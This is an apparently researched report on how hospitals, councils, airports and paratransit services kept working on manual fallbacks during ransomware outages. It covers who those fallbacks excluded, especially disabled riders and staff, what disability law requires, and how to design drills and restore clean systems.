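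The American Hospital Association (2024) surveyed hospitals between March 9 and 12 and received nearly 1,000 responses. More than 80% said the attack had affected their cash flow. Nearly 60% of those, or about half of all respondents, put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. These shares are probably higher than the national figures, because the association was asking the government for help at the time and hospitals in trouble had more reason to reply.

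Billing data point the same way, though. Chief Healthcare Executive (2024) reports that Kodiak Solutions, which sells billing software to more than 1,850 hospitals, estimated that $6.3 billion in hospital payments had been delayed by March 9. That is about $370 million a day. Kodiak also found that the number of claims had fallen by a third and their total value by 63%. If both figures describe the same claims, the missing ones were worth almost twice the average, so larger bills were delayed more often than smaller ones.

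Emergency advances kept many providers solvent. From March 9, Medicare offered providers up to 30 days' worth of their usual payments, to be repaid from later claims. By the time the program closed in July, Medicare had advanced about $2.55 billion to hospitals and similar institutions and about $717 million to doctors and suppliers, and had recovered nearly all of it. UnitedHealth lent providers nearly $9 billion, interest-free, after hospitals complained that its first offers were too small.

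The recovery rate was high because providers had already done the work and insurers owed them the money, so Medicare was mostly covering a delay. But its program opened 17 days into the outage, by which time a small practice with two weeks of cash would have run out. "This cyberattack is leading me to bankruptcy," one doctor wrote to the American Medical Association. A standing agreement for an insurer to automatically pay last month's average if claims stop arriving for a week would cost little in normal times.

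Two months after the attack, many hospitals were still not fully back to normal. The fallback had let them treat patients, but insurers were applying their ordinary rules and refusing some claims that had arrived late or lacked the advance approval that nobody could get during the outage.

### Two attacks on local government

On the night of October 29, 2023, ransomware hit Südwestfalen-IT, a company that runs computer systems for more than 70 municipalities in western Germany. The company cut its connections to the town halls to stop the attack from spreading. Most councils' own computers were probably undamaged, but the company held the programs and records they used. Websites and email went down, and so did phones in some places. Residents couldn't register a car or a change of address, or apply for an identity card.

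Town halls set up temporary phone numbers and email addresses and tried to keep the most urgent work going, such as recording deaths, which families need done before a funeral. The loss of car registration was surprisingly disruptive, because dealers couldn't hand over cars they had sold. Some residents got help from offices in neighboring districts that used a different IT supplier. Südwestfalen-IT refused to pay the ransom. The first important programs returned after several weeks, but some councils were still without others in spring 2024.

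As far as public accounts show, welfare payments in the region mostly continued, but the accounts include little about how staff made them. The usual emergency method is to ask the bank to repeat last month's payments.

Hackney Council, in London, had to rely on something like this for far longer. In October 2020, attackers encrypted about 440,000 files and deleted about a tenth of the council's backups, according to a 2024 reprimand from Britain's data protection regulator. Some services didn't return to normal until 2022, and recovery cost the council more than £12 million. Staff could still write to each other because Hackney had already moved its email and documents to an outside cloud service. But the attackers reached the older systems, which held the records on benefits, council tax, housing and social care.

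The council kept paying housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent, to existing claimants using the details it had. For months, staff couldn't properly process new claims or changes, so they wrote down what people told them and added it to a backlog. Housing staff logged repairs without seeing a home's history, and tenants couldn't check their rent accounts. The council also couldn't answer the standard legal searches that homebuyers make before a purchase, which delayed sales.

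Repeating an old payment list works well for a month, but the list becomes less accurate over time. If 3% of claims change each month because somebody finds a job, moves or has a baby, 3% of payments are wrong after one month and about 31% after a year (1 − 0.97¹²). Some people will have received too much, which the council will later ask them to return, and others too little to cover the rent. People who became poor after the attack aren't on the list. A council using this method should therefore put its first spare staff on new claims. It should also have a small fund for payments on account, with a limit up to which a clerk can approve them without seeing the file.

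### Checking in passengers by hand

The American company Collins Aerospace supplies software that lets several airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. Late on September 19, 2025, ransomware disabled the software at airports including Brussels, Berlin and London Heathrow. The attack did not affect planes, runways or air traffic control.

Staff wrote boarding passes and bag tags by hand, and airlines brought in laptops and tablets to reach their own booking systems. Staff have to check handwritten passes against a passenger list so that two people don't get the same seat and the crew knows who is on board. Luggage-sorting machines can't read handwritten tags, so somebody has to carry or direct each bag.

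Brussels had the worst disruption. It canceled about 25 departures on Saturday and 50 of 257 on Sunday. It then asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of the 276 departures planned for Monday because Collins had not yet delivered a secure replacement. Most flights ran at Heathrow, where British Airways kept working largely as usual on a backup system. Berlin kept operating mainly through manual work, with long delays, and was still partly manual the following week.

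When check-in staff have to write boarding passes and bag tags by hand, asking passengers to check in online and travel without large bags may save more flights than calling in extra staff. An airport can do this by text message the night before. Suppose a flight has 170 passengers and four check-in desks, each open for two hours. If writing out a pass and a bag tag takes four minutes, the desks can handle 120 people, so 50 miss the flight or it leaves late. If half the passengers have checked in on their phones and have only hand luggage, the other 85 need less than six of the eight available hours of desk time, and everybody gets on.

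Canceling flights early was also a form of degraded mode. Passengers who learn on Sunday that their Monday flight is canceled can stay at home, and more desks are available for the remaining flights. The repair was slow, partly because technicians had to visit many machines in person. The BBC reported, citing an internal Heathrow memo, that Collins had rebuilt its systems and then found the intruders still inside.

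### Forms, staff, money or records

Forms were not the main limit in any of these cases. Offices could print or improvise them within a day or two, and the real shortages differed:

| Case | First shortage | Shortage after several weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies using Change | Answers from insurers | Little, since the network had returned |
| Clinics and hospitals using Change | Staff to send claims another way | Money |
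| Südwestfalen-IT | Records that existed but were out of reach | Staff to clear the backlog |
| Hackney | Records | Records, then staff to rebuild them |
| Collins Aerospace | Staff and desks | Few, since most flights had resumed |

Money was easier to supply than staff or records, since the government and UnitedHealth could lend within days of deciding to. The effect on each hospital still depended on its cash reserves, whether it had a second supplier and how heavily it relied on Change, according to the American Hospital Association. Institutions that cannot find staff at short notice can reduce the work, as Brussels did. Missing records are the worst shortage because neither money nor extra clerks can replace information that nobody recorded elsewhere.

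The two councils need different plans, even though residents of both are told at the counter that their file isn't available. A town whose records are safe with a supplier that is offline needs a way to keep services running for some weeks, and perhaps help from a neighboring town that uses another system. A town that may have lost its records needs its own copy. For benefits, that copy could be a monthly export of each claimant's name, address, bank details, payment amount and the reason for the payment, encrypted and kept off the network, with the key in a different safe.

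## Finding out whom the fallback excludes

Hackney's repeated payments reached people who were already on the list and missed those who first needed help after the attack. Paratransit is door-to-door, usually pre-booked transport for people whose disabilities keep them from using ordinary buses and trains. It can fail them in a similar way, and within hours. On August 24, 2025, the Maryland Transit Administration (MTA), which runs public transport in the Baltimore area, reported trouble with its computers. Buses, light rail and subway trains kept running. But riders of Mobility, the MTA's paratransit service, could not book new trips or change existing ones, according to Greig, in *Maryland investigating cyberattack impacting transit service for disabled people*.

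### Why the buses ran and the bookings stopped

A bus driver needs to know the route and the timetable, but not who the passengers are, because they come to the stop. If every office computer fails overnight, the driver can still leave at 6:10 and stop at the usual corners.

Before setting off, a paratransit driver needs to know whom to pick up, where and when, and where to take them. The scheduler also needs to know whether the rider uses a wheelchair, travels with an attendant or can't wait alone at the curb. Riders share vans, so moving one pickup can make three other people late. All this information is usually in one database, and no driver knows it by heart.

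People who take a van to work in the morning also need a ride home, so an attack at noon leaves them waiting all over the city. A dispatcher therefore first needs a list of the riders who are already out.

### How good Maryland's substitutes were

The MTA honored trips already booked for that week and sent everyone else to Call-A-Ride, a program in which riders deal directly with taxi companies. According to StateScoop's *Maryland paratransit service interrupted by cyber incident*, the state warned that riders might not get the kind of vehicle or the ride time they requested. Someone in a heavy powered wheelchair who has to be at work by nine needs both. UZURV, one of the Call-A-Ride companies, describes its service as sedan-based. A folding wheelchair may fit in the trunk of a sedan, but a powered one won't.

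On Friday, August 29, the MTA added rides from the company Hart to Heart for people who use mobility devices, but only to urgent medical appointments, according to CBS News' *MTA offering emergency ride option for mobility device users after cyberattack*. That afternoon the MTA also opened an interim phone line for booking ordinary Mobility trips.

| Substitute | Wheelchair user with a hospital appointment | Wheelchair user going to work | Rider who can use a car, going to work |
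|---|---|---|---|
| Call-A-Ride, from the start | Only if a suitable vehicle is free | Only if a suitable vehicle is free | Yes, at an uncertain time |
| Hart to Heart, from August 29 | Yes, if the appointment is urgent | No | No |
| Phone booking, from August 29 | Yes, after a wait | Yes, after a wait | Yes, after a wait |

So for five days, a wheelchair user with a job had no substitute to rely on. The phone line solved that problem but was slow. Pat Mochel, who books trips for her adult son, told The Baltimore Banner (2025) that she called 15 minutes after the call center opened one Friday and was 106th in line. The call took 45 minutes, so the center was answering about 2.4 callers a minute. On a later call she was 145th, about an hour's wait at the same rate. Another rider, Ariela Castellano Ortega, switched to commercial rideshares and called the service basically "unusable." A Mobility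 trip can cost as little as $2.20, so ten trips a week could cost $22, compared with $150 for rideshares at an assumed $15 a ride.

The booking rules probably made the phone queue longer. At first, callers could book only for the next two days (WMAR, *MTA provides update on their mobility service following cybersecurity incident*), so someone who travels five days a week would have had to call three times. By September 22, riders could book seven days ahead (Maryland Transit Administration, *Cybersecurity Incident Update*, 2025), so one call was enough. When Montreal's transit agency, the STM, reopened phone booking after a ransomware attack in October 2020, it asked riders to call only about the next day's trips, to keep the line free (STM, 2020). A short window stops early callers from taking every place, which helps if vans are scarce. A longer window is better if the phone line is the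 bottleneck, as it seems to have been in Baltimore.

Riders still could not book online a month after the attack. CBS News' *Maryland transit services for disabled return, 1 month after cyberattack* suggests that they could not book at all until then, but the MTA says phone booking was available from August 29, and Mochel's calls support the MTA's account.

The agency's list of services "operating normally" during the first week included Mobility, presumably because the vans were still making trips from earlier bookings. A service can have an excellent on-time record even when nobody can book new trips. The subway wasn't fully normal either, because the attack put elevators at its stations out of service on August 25. A wheelchair user who gave up on Mobility and tried the train might not have reached the platform.

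Anyone planning to use Call-A-Ride as the fallback again should check what it can do now. *Riders with disabilities say MTA's new paratransit system leaves them stranded* (Zawodny, 2026) reports that in November 2026, riders said changes to the program had left them stranded at work and caused them to miss medical appointments. CBS News' *MTA's Call-A-Ride program faces major issues* (2026) reports similar complaints from older riders trying to get to surgery. These problems arose without a cyberattack, so Call-A-Ride probably can't take on another service's riders during one.

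### What other cities did with the bookings they had

London, like Maryland, still made trips that riders had already booked when Transport for London (TfL) restricted its own systems during a cyberattack in September 2024. TfL said its Dial-a-Ride service had stopped taking new bookings. Staff had only limited access to their computers and email, and had fallen so far behind with requests that TfL suspended new ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Ongoing TfL cyber attack takes out Dial a Ride service*. Within days, the service was taking essential bookings by phone.

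Montreal honored only bookings riders made before 9:15 p.m. on October 18, although the outage began the following afternoon. The last usable copy of the booking list probably dated from the evening of the 18th. If so, someone who booked on the morning of the 19th lost the trip because the copy, though less than a day old, did not include the booking.

St. Louis had the worst failure of this kind. Attackers hit its transit agency early on Monday, October 2, 2023, and its Call-A-Ride vans ran only dialysis trips until 12:30 p.m. on Tuesday (Cella, 2023, *October 3, 2023 Metro Transit Statement on Service*). The agency thought it had contained the breach, but on Saturday it detected a second problem and canceled all of that weekend's Call-A-Ride trips, while buses and trains ran on their normal weekend schedules. It had no way to contact the people who had booked vans. Annette Nowakowski, who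 is blind, had booked a 7:16 a.m. van to a festival celebrating disability. By 8:30 it hadn't come and nobody was answering the phone. "I guess I'm not going anywhere today," she said in KSDK's *Metro Transit deals with cyberattack, leaving riders with disabilities stranded*. Some vans returned on Sunday afternoon for riders who already had bookings.

With a printed list of the weekend's riders and their phone numbers, somebody could have called Nowakowski on Saturday morning, or on Friday night if the list had included a second way to reach her, though she still would not have had a van.

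Honolulu's Handi-Van service also lost its recent bookings, in a 2021 cyberattack, but kept its vans running. Attackers hit its servers at about 1 a.m. on a Thursday. The city asked passengers to call and book again, and staff radioed the trips to about 120 drivers, using old reservation logs to identify recurring trips. According to Civil Beat's *Handi-Van Servers Hit By A Cyberattack, Forcing Passengers To Rebook Rides*, the service accommodated everyone who called. It didn't know how many people with bookings never called, perhaps because they hadn't heard that they needed to rebook.

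Honolulu also had spare capacity because the pandemic had cut demand from about 4,000 trips a day to 2,500, which the city's transport director said helped. St. Louis had no such slack, as its service was already turning down 17% of requests in the ten weeks before the attack, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Disability rights advocates decry Metro Transit’s Call-A-Ride as unreliable*.

### Deciding which trips are essential

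When a fallback service has too few places, its operators have to choose whom to serve. St. Louis gave priority to dialysis trips. Montreal ran only medical trips on the first day and added work trips the next, according to Tripwire's *Montreal Public Transport Agency Discloses Ransomware Attack*. After ransomware hit the Toronto Transit Commission (TTC) in October 2021, the agency used a recording on its Wheel-Trans phone line to ask riders to postpone their trips if possible.

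Jennifer Conroy, a Wheel-Trans rider who was having trouble with her sight, missed an eye appointment because the service told her it wasn't an emergency, according to Global News' *‘We feel isolated’: TTC Wheel-Trans users unable to schedule rides* (2021). A booking clerk can't judge whether an eye appointment is an emergency, but could ask what would happen if the rider went a week later, and pass doubtful cases to a nurse. Before an attack, planners could also agree with local clinics on a list of urgent trips, including non-medical ones such as buying food or getting to a job the rider would otherwise lose.

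Toronto restored online Wheel-Trans booking for most riders four days after it failed (CP24's *TTC restores Wheel-Trans booking system following ransomware attack* (2021)). Two days later, some riders were still having trouble, according to CP24's *TTC board to hold emergency meeting over ransomware attack*. The City of Toronto's *TTC Cybersecurity Audit Phase 1* rightly calls the Wheel-Trans program "a critical reservation application." An agency that uses that label should also have a way to take reservations without the application.

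The Santa Clara Valley Transportation Authority (VTA) in California is harder to compare. VTA (2023) says it fended off an attack in April 2021, but that is the agency's own judgment of its network defense and doesn't show how paratransit riders got around that week.

### How little anyone has counted

Almost everything known about these outages comes from news reports and the agencies' own statements. Reporters found riders who were willing to talk, and the agencies had reason to stress what still worked. There seem to be no published counts of missed appointments, lost wages or injuries for any of the seven cities and regions above, and few counts of missed trips.

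St. Louis Public Radio reports nearly 5,700 trips in the ten weeks before the attack, but that would be less than one trip a day for each of the 122 vans, so the figure is probably weekly. That makes about 800 trips a day. The station reports that service was down for about three days, so riders may have missed up to 2,400 trips, minus the dialysis runs, but nobody knows how many of the missed trips mattered as much as Conroy's.

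An agency could easily collect the missing numbers by keeping a paper tally of calls, refused trips and riders it failed to reach. It should also count callers who hang up, because someone who gives up after 40 minutes on hold would not be recorded as a refused trip.

### Testing other fallbacks

Planners can apply the same test to any fallback by asking what a person must be able to do at each step, such as see, hear, hold a pen, travel or remember a number. In the table, "inferred" means the exclusion follows from how the fallback works, but no well-documented case from a cyberattack confirms it.

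| Fallback | Whom it may exclude | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phone line instead of an app | People who can't wait on hold | Documented in Baltimore and Toronto |
| Phone line instead of an app | Deaf people, people who can't speak | Inferred |
| Taxis instead of adapted vans | People who can't leave their wheelchair | The MTA's warning is documented, the number of people affected is unknown |
| Paper forms | Blind people, people who can't write by hand | Inferred |
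| Cash | People who can't get to a cash machine or shop | Inferred |
| Offline card payment with a PIN | People who can't remember or type a PIN | Inferred |
| Spoken instructions | Deaf people, people who speak another language, people with dementia or a learning disability | Inferred |
| Handbells in place of call alarms | Patients who can't move their hands | Inferred |

A blind person may normally fill in forms with a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. When a clerk hands them a paper form instead, they need someone to read out the questions and write down the answers. In a crowded clinic, that can mean giving their medical history within earshot of strangers. To protect their privacy, the clinic needs a free member of staff and a quiet room, both scarce during an outage.

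Deaf people can make phone calls through text relay, in which an operator reads out what they type and types back what the other person says. Callers reach it by dialing 711 in the US, or by dialing 18001 before the number in Britain. The institution needs no special equipment, but a relay call takes longer than an ordinary one. It may also begin with the operator explaining the service, which a hurried clerk could mistake for a sales call. An institution that has published an emergency number should call it through the relay service to check that staff don't hang up.

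Cash is a poor backup for someone who can't leave home. They may normally pay for groceries online, and if that stops, they must give their card and PIN to a neighbor or ask for credit. Home-care agencies could arrange for a local shop to deliver groceries and bill for them later. Sweden's offline payment scheme requires a physical card and its PIN, so someone who normally taps a phone and whose hands shake too much to type would need another way to pay.

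Spoken instructions are quick to give but easy to forget. A person with dementia who hears that her clinic has moved to another building for the week may not remember it by the time she gets there. One sheet in plain language, with a map and a phone number, helps her, her family, and people who read English better than they understand it spoken. The institution should print the most common messages in other languages in advance, since staff may not be able to reach an interpreter or a translation website during the outage.

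Hospitals also lose their record of which patients need help communicating. In England, the NHS's Accessible Information Standard requires services to record and flag these needs, but the flag is usually in the computer. A nurse working from a new paper chart may not know that the patient who isn't answering her is deaf. The admission form should include a question about communication needs, and staff should write the answer on the front of the chart. Staff who identify patients by asking for a name and date of birth also need another method for those who can't answer, such as checking the wristband with a relative.

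### Disabled staff

An outage can also stop disabled employees from working, even when the fallback works well for everyone else. A receptionist with low vision may use a magnifier program, a doctor with a hand injury may dictate notes, and a deaf manager may follow meetings through live captions. Switching to paper takes away all of these tools. A clean replacement laptop may not have the software, and a program that has to check its license over the network may stop working for the reasons described earlier. There are few if any published accounts of this happening, so its frequency is unknown.

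The remedy depends on the person, so the manager has to ask each one before an outage. Some can work normally with one offline laptop that has their software and settings on it. Others may prefer a different job during the outage. The blind member of a call center team, for example, might take calls while a colleague writes down the bookings. The IT department should also add assistive programs to the list of software it restores early, because they have few users and could easily end up near the bottom.

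### What the law requires

Neither US nor UK disability law has a general exemption for computer failures, but neither sets out what a fallback must contain.

The US rules are most specific about paratransit. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a city that runs buses or subways on fixed routes must also provide comparable paratransit, according to the federal regulations in the eCFR. It must run on the same days and during the same hours as the fixed routes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *How are the operating hours of complementary paratransit service determined?*. Agencies must also provide a trip when a rider asks the day before, and they may not rank trips by purpose. The regulations prohibit substantial numbers of denied, missed or very late trips, according to the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF, 2010). In Maryland, a Justice Department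 investigation found violations involving late, missed and long trips in 2023, before the cyberattack.

If these rules are read literally, several of the fallbacks above broke them, since Maryland took no bookings for five days and St. Louis ranked trips by purpose. But operational problems from causes beyond an agency's control, such as unexpected bad weather, don't count toward an illegal pattern. No court seems to have decided whether a cyberattack qualifies, and the answer may depend on how well the agency had prepared. An agency that plans to run only dialysis trips should take legal advice before it needs the plan.

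The closest US precedent is a case about hurricane planning, *Brooklyn Center for Independence of the Disabled v. Bloomberg* (2013). A federal judge ruled that New York City had discriminated against disabled people by failing to plan for their needs in large disasters, according to *Brooklyn Center for Independence of the Disabled v. Mayor Bloomberg* by Disability Rights Advocates, which represented the plaintiffs. WNYC's *Ruling On NYC Disaster Plans For Disabled May Have Far Reach* reports that the judge praised the city's work on emergency planning but found its evacuation plans inadequate and its shelters inaccessible. *The Right to Be Rescued* explains that US law had previously left open how far governments had to plan for disabled people in emergencies. One trial court's ruling doesn't bind the others, and a ransomware attack is less deadly than a flood. Still, a city that writes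 an outage plan without considering disabled residents would be making the same kind of mistake.

US public bodies must also communicate with disabled people as effectively as with everyone else, unless doing so would be an undue burden. Transit agencies must repair broken elevators promptly and take reasonable steps to help people who depend on them. Employers must make reasonable accommodations for disabled staff.

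In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. The duty is anticipatory, so a council or shop has to think about disabled customers in general before anyone complains. Employers have a narrower duty, which applies to particular employees whose disability they know or should know about. Public bodies must also consider equality when they make decisions, including how to write a continuity plan. Britain has no general equivalent of the US rule that ties paratransit to bus hours, so a Dial-a-Ride user would have to argue about what was reasonable.

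The duty still applies in an emergency, though what is reasonable can change. In 2021, the High Court in London ruled that the government had broken the Act by holding two televised Covid briefings without a sign language interpreter. An institution that announces an outage by video could make the same mistake.

### Lessons from the pandemic

The National Academies' *Transportation for People with Disabilities and Older Adults During COVID-19* (2024) is a better source than the news reports for how transport agencies treat disabled riders under pressure. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, surveyed and interviewed North American transport organizations, and held focus groups with riders. They found that the arrangements disabled riders need can "get lost in the shuffle" of an emergency.

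Sensible general rules can exclude people. Many agencies told bus passengers to board at the rear door to protect drivers, then had to make exceptions because the wheelchair lift was at the front. "Book by phone" and "exact cash only" can do the same during a cyberattack, so planners should write the exceptions along with the rules.

The researchers also call it a misconception that disabled people use only paratransit. Many take ordinary buses for some trips, so a plan that protects the vans but lets elevators and stop announcements fail will still strand people. They recommend working with community organizations and cite earlier advice to use every available medium because some riders have no internet access. St. Louis had to rely on the news and social media to reach its weekend riders. Calling local disability groups, which have their own phone lists, might have reached more of them.

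The study can show which riders planners forget, but not how to schedule 2,500 trips from a paper list during a cyberattack. In the pandemic, agencies generally still had their booking systems, and many had fewer passengers.

### A checklist

1. Print the next two days' trips every evening, with each rider's name, phone number, addresses, times and needs. For a service that makes 2,500 trips a day, that is 5,000 trips, or 200 pages each evening at 25 trips a page. Lock the list up and shred old copies, because it shows when disabled people will be away from home. An encrypted laptop that stays off the network can do the same job if it has its own printer.
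2. Offer standing bookings for regular trips, such as dialysis three times a week, and keep that list on paper too. US rules let agencies set priorities by purpose for standing bookings, which they can't do for ordinary ones.
3. Sign taxi contracts that specify the number of wheelchair-accessible vehicles, the latest pickup time, help to the door, and the fare the rider pays. Ask whether the company's dispatch system depends on the agency's.
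4. Publish a text number or relay instructions beside every emergency phone number, and offer to call people back.
5. Store large-print copies of the main forms and notices, plain-language versions, and translations into the most common local languages. Name the staff who will read and write for people who can't use any of them.
6. Ask about communication needs on every paper admission or application form.
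7. Agree with each disabled employee on how they will work during an outage.
8. Invite disabled users to drills, and pay them for their time.

Standing bookings do the most to shorten the phone queue. Suppose a service makes 2,500 trips a day and each call books a trip out and a trip home in five minutes:

1,250 calls × 5 minutes = 104 staff hours, or about 14 people

If 40% of the trips are standing bookings:

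750 calls × 5 minutes = 62.5 staff hours, or about nine people

Taxi contracts are realistic only if the minimum service level is low. If 30% of those 2,500 trips need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle and each vehicle makes 12 trips a day, the service needs 63 vehicles, which few taxi companies have standing idle. If only a tenth of the wheelchair trips are urgent, seven vehicles can cover the urgent ones.

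The last item on the checklist would probably reveal problems nobody in the office has thought of. VTA held its first cybersecurity drill in 2023, with the federal transport security agency and other local public bodies. Drills like that test whether the agencies can work together, but the organizers have to ask a deaf rider to try booking a van while the website is down to find out whether it is possible.

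## Training staff, running drills and returning to normal

Fallbacks get worse when nobody uses them, and most institutions use theirs only in an emergency. During a drill, a deaf rider can show staff that she can't use the backup phone line. When staff repeat the drill a year later, they may find that the number has changed and that the clerk who knew how to take relay calls has left.

### Why fallbacks decay

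Skill fades even in people who stay in the job. Psychologists pooled 189 results on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. They found almost no loss right after training and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If skill follows a bell curve, the average person would by then do worse than about 92% of newly trained people. The figure is rough because earlier reviews used a modest number of studies, most of which followed people only briefly. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers far more evidence, with 1,344 results from 457 reports.

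People retain physical skills and skills that depend on speed better than those that need thought and accuracy. A water operator will probably remember how to turn a pump switch to Hand long after forgetting how to work out a chlorine dose. In a hospital, the skills that fade fastest are likely to be those where mistakes are dangerous, such as copying a drug chart correctly.

Staff at King's College Hospital in London had to switch to paper charts without warning when the computer system in intensive care went down. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) later compared the paper charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions. It found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, even though pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts.

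Practice would reduce such errors but wouldn't eliminate them. In a Chinese hospital where nurses still used paper every day, 35 of 500 sampled paper records contained wrong data and 78 had something missing, according to *The effect of nursing participation*. After the hospital introduced an electronic system, the numbers were 7 and 16 out of 450. Even a hospital that trains its staff well should therefore keep the second checks on high-risk drugs.

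Paper forms go out of date as the work changes. Suppose a hospital adds a question about blood thinners to its electronic admission screen, and nobody adds it to the paper form. During an outage, staff who rely on the screen to prompt them won't ask the question. Forms that predate the computers are even further out of date. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommends in *Preserving patient safety after a cyberattack* (2023) that paper forms match current screens and workflows. Whoever approves a change to a screen should have to update the paper form the same day.

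Supplies expire or go missing as batteries go flat, bleach weakens, and people borrow the handbells. One Boston-area hospital keeps a "downtime code cart" on each unit, modeled on the carts that hold resuscitation equipment. A break-away lock shows whether anyone has opened the cart since it was last restocked, but someone still has to open it on a schedule to check that the forms inside are current.

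### How long to prepare and how long institutions practice

The Joint Commission's 2023 alert advises hospitals to prepare for life-critical and safety-critical technology to be offline for four weeks or longer. The Commission's binding standards require hospitals to analyze their hazards, keep a continuity plan and train staff, but they do not include the four-week figure. That figure comes from a podcast interview with John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser. Riggi has also said that critical systems often take three to four weeks to restore and noncritical ones longer, according to *Why hospitals should prepare for a month of downtime after cyberattack* in Becker's Hospital Review.

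In May 2026, the two organizations launched the Cyber Resilience Readiness program, a voluntary program aimed at outages of 30 days or longer (American Hospital Association, 2026). It is the closest thing to a successor to the alert. Hospitals start with a free self-assessment of about 60 questions, which takes half an hour to an hour, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Is your hospital ready for a prolonged IT outage?*. They can then pay $2,000 for experts to review the results, or apply for certification.

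Certification is the stricter test. Under the Joint Commission's *Cyber Resilience Readiness Certification Review Process Guide* (2026), a reviewer visits about five departments and has staff walk through their manual procedures for selected patients. The reviewer also asks how the annual exercises stressed those procedures and how the hospital tested the changes it made afterward. But the guide sets no minimum length for an exercise, so a hospital could apparently be certified for 30-day readiness after an afternoon-long drill.

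Nearly one in five victims in the Sophos survey needed more than 30 days to recover, and CISA wants infrastructure operators to prepare for disruptions lasting months.

In practice, hospitals run much shorter drills. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, runs them every quarter. Stephenson (2024), in *Clinical Notes from the CNIO*, reports that the April 2024 drill was the first to cover all areas of its hospitals and drew 396 responses. The use of a response count suggests that staff answered questions about procedures instead of working a shift on paper. Stephenson, the system's chief nursing informatics officer, acknowledged that cyberattacks usually cause much wider outages lasting days or weeks, and said the drills would become more comprehensive.

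Suncoast Health ran one of the longer exercises, a 48-hour wargame described in Digital Health Insights' *Would your hospital survive 48 hours without Epic?* (2026). Epic is a widely used electronic record system.

Planned maintenance gives staff some practice, but at the easiest time. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that turned off its main system from 2:00 to 3:30 a.m. after warning every department. The hospital had 1,936 inpatients, but staff issued only 22 prescriptions during the shutdown, using a backup computer program. They took almost 19 minutes on average to carry out each one. Planners can't use that average to predict how long prescriptions would take on paper on a Monday morning.

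Many hospitals may not drill for cyberattacks at all. In a survey of 57 US hospital emergency managers between 2019 and 2021, 43 worked at hospitals that had never activated an emergency response for a cyberattack. Only 16 of those hospitals had held a cyber drill or tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a scenario. The survey is small, and it predates most of the attacks in this report, so the share of hospitals that have held such exercises is probably higher now.

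### A drill that tests something

One reason to keep drills short is safety. If paper charts lead to one mistake for every two patients, a hospital shouldn't put real patients on paper for three days just to find out how staff cope.

A longer drill is safer if, while the ward works on paper, one nurse or pharmacist who isn't counted in the shift's staffing enters each order into the computer as it arrives. If the computer warns of an allergy or a wrong dose, this checker steps in before anyone gives the drug, then records the error. Covering one ward for three days takes nine eight-hour shifts, or $2,880 at $40 an hour. The laboratory and pharmacy have to take part, because otherwise the drill tests only the ward's own paperwork and not the links between departments.

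The checker's error counts can also be used to compare drills. At the King's error rate, a checker would find about 17 mistakes on a 30-bed ward. If the count is ten in the next drill, the ward may have improved, but counts this small vary by about four either way by chance, so the evidence is weak. A drop from 68 to 40 across four wards would be much stronger evidence. Other useful measures are orders completed per hour and minutes from order to result, both compared with a normal shift.

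Managers can tell staff that a drill will happen this month without giving the day or hour. The senior nurse on duty should be able to refuse the drill if the ward is already in trouble. Some drills should start at night. *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* describes tabletop exercises where clinicians recalled the chaos of switching to paper prescribing overnight without clear leadership or a clear protocol. Senior staff suggested action cards, which list what each person does first.

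On the second day of a drill, staff find out whether anyone ordered more forms and whether the offline copy of the records is still useful. On the third day, they have to make decisions about patients whose tests can't wait any longer. An institution that can't hold a three-day drill can start on day three, with a stack of prepared charts that already contain a missing signature, a dose changed overnight and an order that never came back. Managers can rehearse week three in a meeting room, using a list of postponed patients and a rota with two key people off sick. AMC PSO, a patient safety organization for academic medical centers, advises planning substitutes for key leaders so that the leaders can rest.

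Testing the shift handover takes a few minutes. Just before the shift change, a checker adds a new dose to a fictional patient's chart. After the handover, the checker asks the incoming nurse when the next dose is due and how large it is. A wrong answer means the handover routine needs work, even if the nurse remembers the training.

AMC PSO also found that IT departments and hospital operations still tend to plan separately. It recommends that they drill together and suggests inviting the cyber insurer and the FBI. Wells (2026), in *FAIRFIELD MEMORIAL HOSPITAL PARTICIPATES IN STATEWIDE CYBERATTACK EMERGENCY PREPAREDNESS DRILL*, reports that hospitals across Illinois drilled together on November 4. A joint drill can reveal that three hospitals are all counting on the same neighbor, which none of them could find out by drilling alone.

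Drills elsewhere can follow the same pattern. A water utility could run one lift station by hand for 24 hours while control room staff watch the readings. A benefits office could decide 20 new claims on paper and compare the results with the computer's.

### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

The quickest way to check whether staff know the fallback procedures is to ask them. *End user experiences of an electronic health records platform* reports a survey at a Kenyan hospital that had moved to electronic records. Of the respondents, 95.9% said they had received adequate training on the system, but only 27.2% thought there were procedures for continuing care when it was down. Such procedures may have existed, but they would have been little help if nearly three-quarters of respondents didn't know about them.

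Other signs:

- Nobody on the ward can remember when they last wrote a prescription by hand. William Walders of the Joint Commission suggested this question to Fierce Healthcare.
- The hospital group has a plan, but the individual hospital or ward doesn't. Walders called this a common problem in larger organizations.
- Every drill has started at an announced time on a weekday.
- The last drill found no problems, or found the same ones as the drill before.
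- Nobody has ever filled in the forms with a real case.
- The plan ends on the day the computers come back.

### Proving that restored systems are clean

Nobody can prove that an intruder has gone, but technicians can make it unlikely that they bring one back when they restore systems. The safest method is to build a new network and move data into it piece by piece. The hospital in *When all computers shut down* did this, scanning its data for malware and approving each restored database before anyone used it. DysruptionHub reports that Community Medical Center in Nebraska replaced its computers and network.

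Whoever decides when each system is ready to return to use should work from a written list that covers where the software came from, who scanned the data, whether the passwords are new, and how many days the system has run under close watch without suspicious traffic. That person should not be the manager whose department is losing money while it waits. When Collins Aerospace rebuilt its airport software, it reportedly found the intruders still inside.

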